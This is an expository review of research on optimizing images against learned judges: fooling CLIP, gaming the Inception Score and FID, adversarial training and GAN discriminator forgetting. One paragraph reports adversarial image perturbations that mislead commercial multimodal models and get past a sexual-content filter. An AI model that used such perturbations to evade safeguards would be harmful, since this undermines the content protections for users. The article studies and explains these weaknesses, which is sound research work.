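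According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), CLIP's training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the image's similarity to the other captions in the batch. So CLIP also learns by comparison, and its training never penalizes an image for being impossible as a photograph.

Gradient ascent on raw pixels raises CLIP's score easily but usually produces something that looks like noise. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) attributes this to compression. CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers of an image to 512, so many images share nearly the same vector, including both pictures of the thing described and noise-like patterns. The score can't separate the two groups, and nothing in a search that treats every pixel as independent favors the pictures.

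### Keeping the search among pictures

Searching through the input of a pretrained generator made refinement against GAN discriminators safer. It helps here too, but isn't always enough. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) searched only among images that BigGAN, a large pretrained GAN, can produce. Starting from an image of a dog, it maximized CLIP's score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the result was still a dog, slightly recolored.

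To fix this, they averaged the score over copies of the image with random changes to color, position and size and with patches cut out. A cat is still recognizable after these changes, but a fragile pattern of pixels can raise the average much only if it works on most of the copies. With the averaged score, the same search turned the dog into a white cat. Raising the averaged score raised the ordinary score by a similar amount, but raising the ordinary score did not do the same for the averaged score.

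Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, also combined a pretrained generator with altered copies of the image. They adjusted the internal code that the generator, VQGAN, turns into a picture, and penalized large values in that code, which removed patches of unwanted texture. People rated how well the results matched 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 with one image per prompt, while the best competing model averaged 3.3 with the best of five images. The team chose the prompts. They also told raters to put matching the text above image quality, so the ratings are evidence that the pictures showed the right things, not that they looked real.

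Fort and Whitaker got recognizable pictures without any generator. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, writes the image as a sum of components $P_r$ at resolutions $r$ from 1×1 to 224×224, all stretched to full size, and optimizes every component at once:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The formula can still represent any image, including noise, but it changes which images the search reaches first. One cell of a 7×7 component controls a 32×32-pixel block, so its gradient is roughly the sum of 1,024 pixel gradients. That sum is 1,024 times as large as a single pixel gradient if they are all equal, but typically only about 32 times as large if their signs are random. Changes that are consistent across a whole region therefore grow much faster than pixel noise. This is probably part of why the method works, although Fort and Whitaker write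 that they lack a complete theory.

The optimization ran for 100 steps against three CLIP models, using 32 copies of the image per step, each randomly shifted and with noise added. Optimizing the pixels alone gave the usual noise. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gave some structure, and also optimizing at several resolutions gave coherent scenes, such as an erupting volcano or Cambridge on a winter night. The evidence is mostly example pictures, and quality varied between runs and prompts. Some CLIP models also made particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason.

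CLIP inversion has since become a research tool. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) produces meaningful images from captions in fewer steps than an earlier method. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses inversion to study the geometry of CLIP's vectors.

### One image for many captions

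A search can also raise CLIP's score for many captions at once. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that matches a list of captions better than real pictures do. At each step they raised the score of whichever caption currently matched worst, so that the image couldn't score well on only a few captions.

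One test used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks as captions. The real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. A single unrecognizable image, made by gradient ascent from random noise, scored about 0.54 with all ten. In another test, one image outscored 99.9% of real photographs from the 25 ImageNet classes it targeted and 87% of those from the 975 classes it did not target. Freiberger and colleagues attribute the second result to related meanings among the classes.

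They attribute the problem to the modality gap. CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, so even a perfect photograph of a subject scores only about 0.3, which leaves plenty of room for an image that isn't a photograph to score higher. To test this, they moved the two regions closer together. The fooling image they had made earlier for the 25 classes then outscored only 3.2% of real photographs, but a new image optimized against the altered model outscored 63%. Moving the regions made the attack harder, but much of the apparent protection came from testing images that had been optimized against the original model.

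Their detector, a separate network, recognized fooling images with 99% accuracy. But those images came from a search against CLIP alone, so the result doesn't show how accurate the detector would be if the search also optimized against it. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models similar to CLIP, were also vulnerable. *FoCLIP* (2025) adds terms that balance a higher CLIP score against visual quality, which makes fooling images less conspicuous.

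Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images slightly using public CLIP models and found that the changes reliably misled much newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about what the images showed. Attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past a filter for sexual content succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models.

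*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that image changes optimized against one simple caption, such as "A photo of a [label]", often fail against richer descriptions of the same thing. A judge that averages scores over many descriptions should therefore be harder to exploit, but the CLIPMasterPrints show that a search can target many captions at once.

### Does the judge lack the knowledge, or does the search miss it?

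Nguyen and colleagues favored the explanation that a classifier learns the boundaries between classes rather than what members of a class look like. It can then label a huge region of possible images "lion", even though images of actual lions fill only a small part of that region. Fort and Whitaker draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their volcano images, that CLIP contains rich information about how things look but ordinary gradient ascent fails to bring it out.

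Direct Ascent Synthesis is better evidence for this view than VQGAN-CLIP, because VQGAN-CLIP's generator was trained on images. Direct Ascent Synthesis represents an image as a sum of components at different resolutions. This representation favors smooth, large-scale structure but contains no information about volcanoes, so the plume and the mountain in the volcano image must come from CLIP.

A careful search guided by CLIP can produce a recognizable painting, but CLIP's score still isn't safe to maximize. For the title of the *Mona Lisa*, CLIP can give an unrecognizable image 0.55 when the real painting gets 0.32. An optimizer responds only to this ranking, so it would favor the unrecognizable image.

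Restricting the search to recognizable pictures doesn't remove every exploit either. Fort and Whitaker subtract a fraction of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to give high scores to images that spell out the requested subject. Pictures with writing in them are natural, so the search can match the caption in this easier way without leaving the region where CLIP works.

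### Changing the judge instead of the search

Another way to test the two explanations is to keep the simple search and retrain the judge. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on the worst small change $\delta$ to each training image rather than on the image itself:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

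Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, which are normally too small to notice. Training searches for new harmful changes as the network learns, and the altered lion keeps the label "lion". Unlike adding a batch of fooling images under a new label, this forces the network to stop relying on features that a tiny change can reverse. The features it still uses tend to be larger ones that people can also see.

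To generate an image of a class, Santurkar and colleagues drew a blurry starting point from a Gaussian fitted to real images of that class, then raised the class score by gradient ascent within a limited distance of that point. The results contained recognizable animals and objects, without a generator or hand-made regularizer. On ImageNet, they had an Inception Score of 259, better than BigGAN's 233, but an FID of 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the images are still partly adversarial examples, which transfer to the classifier behind the Inception Score and make its predictions unusually confident. The high score is therefore weaker evidence of realism than the pictures themselves.

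*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) ran the same gradient ascent from noisy gray images on ordinary CLIP models and on copies fine-tuned with adversarial training. The ordinary models produced mainly noise, while the fine-tuned copies produced clearly recognizable features of the requested subject, including famous paintings and public figures. One of the two fine-tuning methods uses no labels and aims to preserve CLIP's original vectors, so it is unlikely to have taught the model what those people look like. The original model probably already contained that information, mixed with features that raise the score just as well but mean nothing to people.

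The fine-tuned models also agreed more often with human judgments of which of two images is more similar to a third. For one common version of CLIP, agreement rose from 85% to about 91%. However, the fine-tuned models were less accurate at classifying ordinary images. Santurkar and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff, since the ImageNet classifier they used to generate their pictures was only 45% accurate.

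Researchers disagree about why adversarial training improves a classifier's gradients. *MAGIC* (2022) describes one proposal that the training makes a network learn higher-level features, and another that it keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which natural images vary. Better gradients help even when a diffusion model already keeps the search close to natural images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier guides a diffusion model to better images than an ordinary classifier does.

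However, adversarial training protects only against changes of roughly the size used in training. In the tests on CLIP, large enough changes reduced the robust models' accuracy to zero. Adversarial training also can't teach a model features that its task doesn't require. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to separate horses from zebras and found that changing an image to raise its "zebra" score could alter the background instead of the animal.

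### Retraining until the classifier becomes a generator

Lazarow, Jin and Tu (2017), in *Introspective Generative Modeling*, took retraining much further, until gradient ascent on the classifier produced the images they wanted. Their classifier labels images as either real or synthesized. It first learns to separate real images from random noise. Gradient ascent then changes the noise until the classifier rates it as more likely real than not. The new images join the synthesized class, the classifier trains again, and gradient ascent resumes from where it stopped.

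The density ratio explains why this can work. If $p_{t-1}$ is the distribution of synthesized images before round $t$ and $q_t$ is the new classifier's probability, the update is

$$p_t(x) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\frac{q_t(\text{real} \mid x)}{q_t(\text{synthesized} \mid x)}\;p_{t-1}(x),$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With an ideal classifier the fraction equals $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_{t-1}(x)$, so $p_{t-1}$ cancels and a single round would reproduce the data exactly. A real classifier can separate photographs from noise by some crude difference, such as smoothness, and its ratio corrects little else. Later rounds have to find the differences that remain.

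With about 70 rounds, Lazarow and colleagues synthesized convincing textures, including bricks with straight lines of mortar. They also generated small faces and house numbers. Their approach resembles the one that failed on handwritten digits, where 14 rounds of retraining left the network as easy to fool as before, but the searches were very different. Nguyen and colleagues started a new search against each finished classifier and pushed its confidence as high as they could. Lazarow and colleagues stopped as soon as an image crossed the classifier's decision boundary, and never tested the classifier on images far from those it had just been trained on.

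They also save the classifier from every round. To make a new image, they start from noise and pass it through all the saved classifiers in order, which can mean 60 to 200 networks. *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the method typically needed 10 to 60 networks for good images. Lazarow and colleagues also tried retraining a single network in every round and using it alone to turn noise into an image, but the images were worse.

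## How can Inception Score and FID improve while images do not?

Unlike classifiers and CLIP, which score one image at a time, the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) score a whole set of images, so they can also reward variety. Both rely on a frozen judge, Inception-v3, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Researchers mostly use the two metrics to compare finished generators. But when they keep whichever model scores best, they are also optimizing the metric, slowly and indirectly, and some have now optimized it directly.

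### How to earn a perfect Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted each generated image to show a recognizable object and the whole set to show many different ones. In the classifier's terms, the label probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ for a single image should concentrate on one class, while their average over all images, $p(y)$, should be spread across many. The Inception Score measures how far the first is from the second:

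$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right]\right).$$

If a generator produces exactly one image per class, and the classifier labels each image with complete confidence, every class has an average probability of 1/1,000. For each image, only the term for its own class is nonzero, and it equals $\ln(1/0.001)$, or $\ln 1{,}000$. The score is therefore 1,000. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, prove that this is the maximum and that the minimum is 1. The formula doesn't use real images or require variety within a class, so a generator can get the maximum score by repeating the same 1,000 images.

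Barratt and Sharma came close to this maximum with gradient ascent on pixels. Their procedure goes through the classes in order and takes 100 small steps toward each one, starting from a new image each time. It scored 986 when it started from random images and about 900 when it started from the outputs of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, while the best published scores at the time were around 10. The images made from the GAN's outputs looked no more natural than the outputs themselves.

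Real photographs score far less than 900. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports a score of 232 for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Barratt and Sharma reported only about 64 for the same images, which is probably too low. They also show that $\ln \text{IS}$ is the uncertainty of the average label minus the average uncertainty of each image's label. They estimate that the average uncertainty is 1.97 bits for these photographs, and the uncertainty of the average label can be as high as 9.97 bits, which would allow a score of about 255.

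A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why real data does not get the highest Inception Score. Suppose the data comes from two classes, with overlapping bell curves centered at −1 and 1. Points near 0 are ambiguous, and an ideal classifier's confidence grows with distance from 0. The generator with the highest score therefore outputs plus or minus infinity with equal probability. Even a uniform distribution from −100 to 100 scores higher than the real one.

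Salimans and colleagues found that the Inception Score agreed well with human ratings of generated images, but that a closely related objective worked less well for training. Barratt and Sharma warn that using the score to choose models or decide when to stop training also optimizes it. This optimization is much weaker than gradient ascent on pixels, and the more likely harm is a misleading ranking. When they replaced one version of Inception-v3 with another of nearly the same accuracy, the score of the real CIFAR-10 images rose from 9.7 to 10.9.

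### What FID compares

FID does use real images. It runs the real and generated sets through Inception-v3 and takes the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. For each set, it calculates the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The distance between the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$) is

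$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature of standard deviation $\sigma$, this becomes $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$.

A standard normal variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. So does a variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal chance, since its mean is 0 and its square is always 1. The distance between them is therefore $(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0$, although the normal variable falls within 0.5 of zero 38% of the time and the other never does. A normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.9 has a worse distance from the standard normal, 0.01.

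In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for every feature distribution with any variation, there is a different distribution at distance zero from it. If the original isn't Gaussian, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is at distance zero. If it is Gaussian, coin flips can again replace it, with one flip for each independent direction of variation. Chen tested this on Inception features, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images as the reference. Another 2,500 real images had an FID of 19.5, while artificial features in two clusters, adjusted to match the reference's mean and covariance, had an FID of 0.003.

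### Lowering FID by choosing among finished images

FID's features are only one linear layer away from the ImageNet class scores, so they mostly describe what distinguishes those classes. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, examined how FID treats generated faces. They added one image at a time to a set of 49,999 and calculated which parts of the new image affected FID most. These parts were usually outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

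They then lowered FID without changing the generator or any of its images. Their simplest method discarded generated images until each ImageNet label was the most likely one as often among the generated images as among the real ones. This cut FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. A stronger method generated 250,000 candidates, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize FID. Drawing 50,000 images according to those weights cut FID from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 on scenes, a 72% reduction for scenes.

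Some of this may be real improvement, because a good generator should match the data's proportions, and rejection sampling with a GAN discriminator makes the same kind of correction. But when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recalculated the distance with CLIP's features, it had fallen by only 4% on faces and 11% on scenes. Faces with visible artifacts were about as common in the most heavily weighted tenth of images as in the least.

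"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" still considers FID dependable for following one training run, detecting failed training and comparing small changes to one setup. FID is less reliable for comparing very different systems, because one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-related details better. The paper compares StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. At similar FIDs, Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and only the Fréchet distance computed from CLIP features reflected this.

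### Early attempts to train on FID

FID is differentiable, so in principle it can serve as a loss, but the matrix square root makes it slow to compute. *Fast Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen and Hvilshøj, 2020) introduced a shortcut for small batches. The formula needs only the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_r\Sigma_g$, a matrix with 2,048 rows. For a batch of 128 generated images, a matrix with 128 rows has the same nonzero eigenvalues. The shortcut computed the exact FID of a batch at least 25 times faster than earlier code.

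They first used it to change the FID without changing how realistic the images looked. They adjusted the pixels of 64 images of random noise for 500 steps, which lowered the FID from 463.9 to 42.6, but the images still looked like noise. They also raised the FID of 64 face photographs to 9,901, and the photographs still looked real. Both final scores come from a comparison with 10,000 photographs not used in the optimization, so the changes did more than exploit chance features of one reference set.

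A 2021 revision of the paper reports training generators on FID. Adding FID to one GAN's usual loss improved its FID from 21.81 to 11.48. Without the discriminator, the images developed artifacts, as did those from Glow, which is not a GAN. Training a pretrained BigGAN on FID added missing heads and beaks to some animals, but it also gave some dogs two heads.

The second head probably results from how Inception computes its features. Each feature is an average over an 8-by-8 grid of positions, so it measures how strongly a pattern appears but not where. If a set of images shows too little dog head on average, adding extra heads brings the average closer to the target, just as adding missing ones does. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that using FID as a loss can improve a generator, but that it was unclear when it would.

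### Noise that scores better than photographs

In a test on a larger set, Chen started from noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a reference sample of ImageNet photographs. The images remained unrecognizable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real photographs measured against the same reference. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 31.1 for the optimized noise and 76.0 for real images.

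An FID of 58.6 seems absurdly high for real photographs when published generators score below 2. The reason is the sample size. Suppose two people each draw $n$ numbers from the same standard normal distribution. By chance, their means will differ slightly, by an average squared difference of $2/n$. Their standard deviations will also differ, by an average squared difference of about $1/n$. The expected distance is therefore about $3/n$ rather than zero, and because both terms are squares, the errors add up instead of canceling. FID accumulates such errors over 2,048 features and about 2.1 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix. Chen's comparisons of real CIFAR-10 images with other real CIFAR-10 images show how large the effect is:

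| Images in each set | FID between two real sets |
|---|---|
| 200 | 121.0 |
| 512 | 76.0 |
| 2,000 | 24.3 |
| 2,500 | 19.5 |
| 25,000 | 2.0 |

With 2,000 or more images, the distance is close to 49,000 divided by the number of images. FIDs from different sample sizes therefore aren't comparable, so Chen's 24.7 can't be judged against the FID of 1 or 2 that a modern generator gets with 50,000 images.

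The sample size also helps explain how optimized noise could get a better FID than real photographs. Held-out photographs differ from the reference sample by chance, but the noise can be fitted to the reference sample's own chance deviations. Part of its advantage is therefore overfitting. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's noise kept its low FID against photographs it had not been fitted to, which suggests that overfitting does not explain the whole advantage.

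### How ZID catches the noise

Chen proposes a test called ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic), which compares pairs of images instead of averages over whole sets. In the coin-flip example, any two draws are either identical or exactly 2 apart, while draws from a normal distribution can differ by any amount. Comparing pairs therefore distinguishes the two variables even though their means and variances are the same.

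ZID pools the real and generated images and measures how similar each pair is in feature space. It adds up the similarities among the real images and, separately, among the generated ones, then compares both totals with what they would be if the images were labeled real or generated at random. If both totals are higher than expected, images resemble their own set more than the other set. If one is higher and the other lower, one set is more tightly clustered. ZID does this with three measures of similarity, one based on ranks and two based on distances at different scales. It combines the six resulting numbers so that weak signals cannot cancel a strong one.

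The noise images scored 17.2, and the held-out photographs scored 0.86. Chen then shuffled the labels 499 times. No shuffle scored as high as the true labels for the noise images, but about a third did for the photographs. The noise images were more alike than the photographs at the broader of the two distance scales and less alike at the finer one.

The test normally yields a p-value, but Chen treats the one for the noise as only descriptive, because the images were fitted to the reference sample rather than drawn independently. A more basic limit is that ZID uses the same Inception features as FID, the only metric the optimization targeted. If someone adjusted each noise image until its features matched those of a different photograph, ZID could not distinguish the noise from the photographs.

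### Training a good generator on FID

Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, made FID practical as a training objective for large generators. A reliable FID takes about 50,000 images, but a training step can usually backpropagate through only about 1,000. FD-loss therefore estimates the mean and covariance from many generated images and sends gradients through only the newest batch. It needs the real images only once, to calculate their mean and covariance.

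The first version keeps a queue of features from recently generated images. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new images, and their features replace the oldest ones in the queue. The loss is the FID of the entire queue, with the older features treated as constants. The second version stores no individual features. It keeps a moving average of the mean, and of the average product of each pair of features, $M$:

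$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_t = \beta\,M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}.$$

The covariance is then $M_t - \mu_t\mu_t^\top$. With $\beta = 0.999$, each new batch contributes a thousandth of the estimate.

To check whether a lower FID meant better images, Yang and colleagues repeated the Fréchet calculation in other feature spaces. The raw distances have very different scales, so they divided each one by the distance that real validation images get in the same space:

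$$\text{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training set})}{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training set})}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the network that computes the features. FDr6 is the average over six networks, and real validation images score exactly 1. The six are Inception-v3, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images), and SigLIP2 (trained to match images with text).

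The main experiments fine-tuned pMF-B, a pretrained generator that makes an ImageNet picture in one pass and isn't a GAN. Lower is better in both columns:

| Features used for training | Estimator | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real validation images) | – | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| None (original generator) | – | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
| Inception | Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 | 10.91 |
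| Inception | Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Inception | Moving average | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | Moving average | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | Moving average | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features with the moving average cut FID by 76%, to less than half the value for real photographs. The mean and covariance of the generated images' Inception features were therefore closer to those of the training set than the photographs' were, but this doesn't make the images more realistic than photographs. FDr6 fell by only 21%. The distance shrank in all six feature spaces, but by only 10% in CLIP's. Yang and colleagues judged the images better than the original generator's, though not as good as those from models trained on newer feature spaces. Training on SigLIP2 alone produced better-formed objects but more than doubled FID.

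With a queue of 500,000, FID was still much better than at the start, but FDr6 was worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to stale features, since much of a queue that long comes from earlier versions of the generator. But age can't be the whole explanation. The features in that queue are about 240 steps old on average, while the batches in the moving average have a weighted average age of about 1,000 steps, and the moving average gave the best FID of all.

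### Why free pixels give noise and a tuned generator gives better pictures

Lowering FID produced both Chen's noise and Yang and colleagues' best pictures. The results differed because of what the optimizer could change and where it started. As with CLIP, pictures and noise can have nearly the same Inception features, so an optimizer that starts from noise and changes pixels directly can lower FID and still end in noise.

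A pretrained generator starts out producing recognizable images. It makes new images at every step, so it can't perfect one fixed batch, and, as in a GAN, it can change its images only through weights that they all share. With a small learning rate, the easiest way to lower FID is therefore to adjust the shapes, textures and proportions it already produces.

This protection has limits. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimized pMF-B for both FID and the Inception Score with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Its Inception Score rose to 660, almost three times that of real photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors. The test changed both the objective and the learning rate, so it doesn't show which change made the images worse.

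A worse starting point also leaves more room for shortcuts. JiT-L normally generates an image by refining it over 50 steps, and its single-step images are useless, with an FID of 292. Training the one-step version on Inception features lowered its FID to 0.77, far better than the 50-step original's 2.59, but its FDr6 was 12.86, worse than the original's 10.73. Training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together gave an FID of 0.85 and an FDr6 of 3.29.

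### Do more feature spaces solve the problem?

FDr6 is not an independent check on a model trained on three of its six feature spaces, so the other three are better evidence. For pMF-H, the largest version of the one-step generator, the average ratio fell from 7.7 to 1.1 in the training spaces and from 6.1 to 2.7 in ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training. Most of the improvement, but not all of it, carried over to the other feature spaces.

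Optimization closed more of the gap in the feature spaces it targeted. The final ratio was 5.77 for CLIP but 0.35 for MAE, which would mean that the generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. An average can also hide such differences. For the original pMF-B, SigLIP2 and CLIP together account for two thirds of FDr6, so progress in those two spaces affects the score much more than progress in the others.

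Using more feature spaces makes it harder, but not impossible, to lower every distance without improving the images. FDr6 still compares only means and covariances, so within each space it can't distinguish between distributions that share both. Chen found this problem in the features of DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, where samples from a fitted Gaussian scored better than held-out real images. The six networks together also reduce a 256 by 256 pixel image from 196,608 numbers to 7,296, so an optimizer that can change pixels freely could look for noise that matches the statistics of real images in all six spaces. Yang and colleagues think some visible flaws are missed by every network they tried.

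They ran a human study to check that they hadn't just found a broader metric that could still be exploited. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes on pairs of three-by-three image grids, choosing the grid with the higher visual fidelity without knowing which model had made it. In all three generator families tested, people preferred the models trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE to the originals. Nine images are too few to judge variety well, so this is mainly evidence that individual pictures improved. People still preferred real validation photographs to images from the most preferred generator, a fine-tuned pMF-H, although its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

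## Why does a discriminator forget faults it once caught?

Retraining a discriminator on the generator's current outputs can teach it to catch a fault it had missed, but nothing in the standard loss preserves that ability. Each update compares real data only with what the generator produces at that moment. Once the generator stops producing a fault, the discriminator gets no new examples of it, and later updates can undo what it learned. The generator can then return to the fault and get a high score again.

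In the example with outputs A, B and C, the discriminator's score for C falls toward 0 once the generator starts producing C, and the generator then stops producing it. After that, C contributes nothing to the loss. But the discriminator computes every score with the same weights, so each update based on A and B also shifts the score for C, and the loss doesn't correct the shift.

### A moving target and overwritten weights

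Some of the discriminator's scores should change as the generator changes. When the generator goes from producing A 90% of the time to 10%, the ideal score of A rises from 0.36 to 0.83. But the ideal score of C is 0 against every generator that produces C, so if the actual score rises, the network has overwritten something that was still correct. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is common in neural networks that learn one task after another.

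A discriminator can also lose useful features simply because the generator keeps changing. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (Chen, Zhai and Houlsby, 2018) points out that the ideal discriminator against a perfect generator outputs 0.5 for every image, so it doesn't need to represent anything about images.

The usual measure of forgetting doesn't separate the two causes. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) take a network's final loss on each earlier task, subtract its loss just after learning that task, and average the differences. For a discriminator, each task is to separate real data from the fakes of one period. Its loss on old fakes can rise because it no longer gives an answer that is still correct, or because the correct answer has changed.

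### Toy tests of forgetting

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, reproduced the problem in the Dirac-GAN, where all the real data sits at 0. The original discriminator's score is a straight line, which can't be low on both sides of the data. They added a hidden layer so that the score could peak at the data, but proved that the best discriminator against a single fake still has no peak.

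In a small example, a discriminator has two hidden units with weights between −1 and 1, and an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1. Real data is at 0 and scores 0. If the current fake is at 1, a score that peaks at 0 can give it −0.9, while one that slopes steadily downward from left to right can give it −2. Training favors the sloping score because it separates the fake from real data better. But the sloping score gives an old fake at −1 a score of 0.2, higher than that of real data.

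When Thanh-Tung and Tran added one old fake from the other side to the training data, the discriminator's score had a peak at 0 by the tenth iteration. Freezing the discriminator then would be safe, since its score would lead the generator to 0 and keep it there, whereas the frozen straight-line discriminator sent the generator to 9.

In another experiment, a GAN was trained on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. By iteration 3,500, the discriminator rated the generator's fakes from iteration 3,000 as real, and the generator kept moving around the circle. On handwritten digits, the scores of a fixed set of old fakes, tracked up to iteration 200,000, wandered apparently at random in a standard GAN but stayed below 0.5 in one with a gradient penalty. These were simple, fully connected networks trained with plain gradient descent. A convolutional network forgot less on celebrity faces,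 but the same design did badly on the more varied CIFAR-10 images.

In *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the discriminator separately from adversarial training. They saved 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals while training a GAN, then trained a new discriminator on each saved set in turn, without the earlier sets. Its accuracy on earlier fakes dropped steeply, even on the immediately preceding set. The test probably exaggerates how abruptly forgetting happens, because they trained the discriminator to convergence on each set, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes only a few training steps between changes in the generator.

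### Lost class information

Chen, Zhai and Houlsby trained a classifier to distinguish one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine, and changed the class every 1,000 iterations. Accuracy fell almost to 0.5 at each change. The drop alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because the correct answers also change. For example, an airplane is a positive example in one task and a negative one in the next. Stronger evidence is that the classifier did no better on its second pass through the ten classes than on its first, so it had kept nothing useful.

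In *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, a fuller account of the same work, Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) looked for the same forgetting in a GAN trained on ImageNet without labels. Every 100,000 steps, they trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from the features in the discriminator's last layer. The classifier's accuracy rose at first, then fell after 500,000 steps. After a million steps, it averaged 7.4% over three runs, while random guessing would average 0.1%.

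The runs behind that average differed widely. Chen, Zhai and Houlsby report nearly the same mean, 7.5%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. Three accuracies can have those statistics only if one is about 22% and the other two are close to zero. Image quality also collapsed in some runs, often after 500,000 steps. The discriminator may have lost class information and then failed to guide the generator, or the generator may have collapsed first, so that the discriminator no longer needed class information to spot its fakes. The measurement can't show which failed first.

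### Penalties that limit overwriting

A gradient penalty reduces forgetting by making what the discriminator has already learned useful against new fakes. If the score peaks at each real image and falls in every direction, fakes score lower wherever the generator moves, and the discriminator has less to relearn. The $R_1$ penalty encourages such peaks by flattening the score at real images, but Thanh-Tung and Tran found that some very noisy digits still outscored real ones. A variant that also penalizes slopes between real and generated images produced wider peaks.

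Momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each update, made the discriminator steadier on the eight clusters. But earlier gradients fade very quickly. With the setting used on digits, a gradient loses half its weight at every step and has 0.1% left after ten. The generated digits still kept changing from one number to another.

To reduce forgetting, Thanh-Tung and Tran propose multiplying the discriminator's loss on real data by 10. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Inception Score over ten runs from 2.05 to 3.38. The wider gradient penalty reached 2.71, and the two together reached 3.04. All of these scores are poor. The weighting adds $\log 10$ to the ideal discriminator's logit for every output, which leaves its ranking of outputs unchanged, so any benefit has to come from how an actual network trains.

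Liang and colleagues borrowed a penalty from continual learning called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It allows the discriminator's weights to change, but makes it costly to change those that mattered for earlier fakes:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

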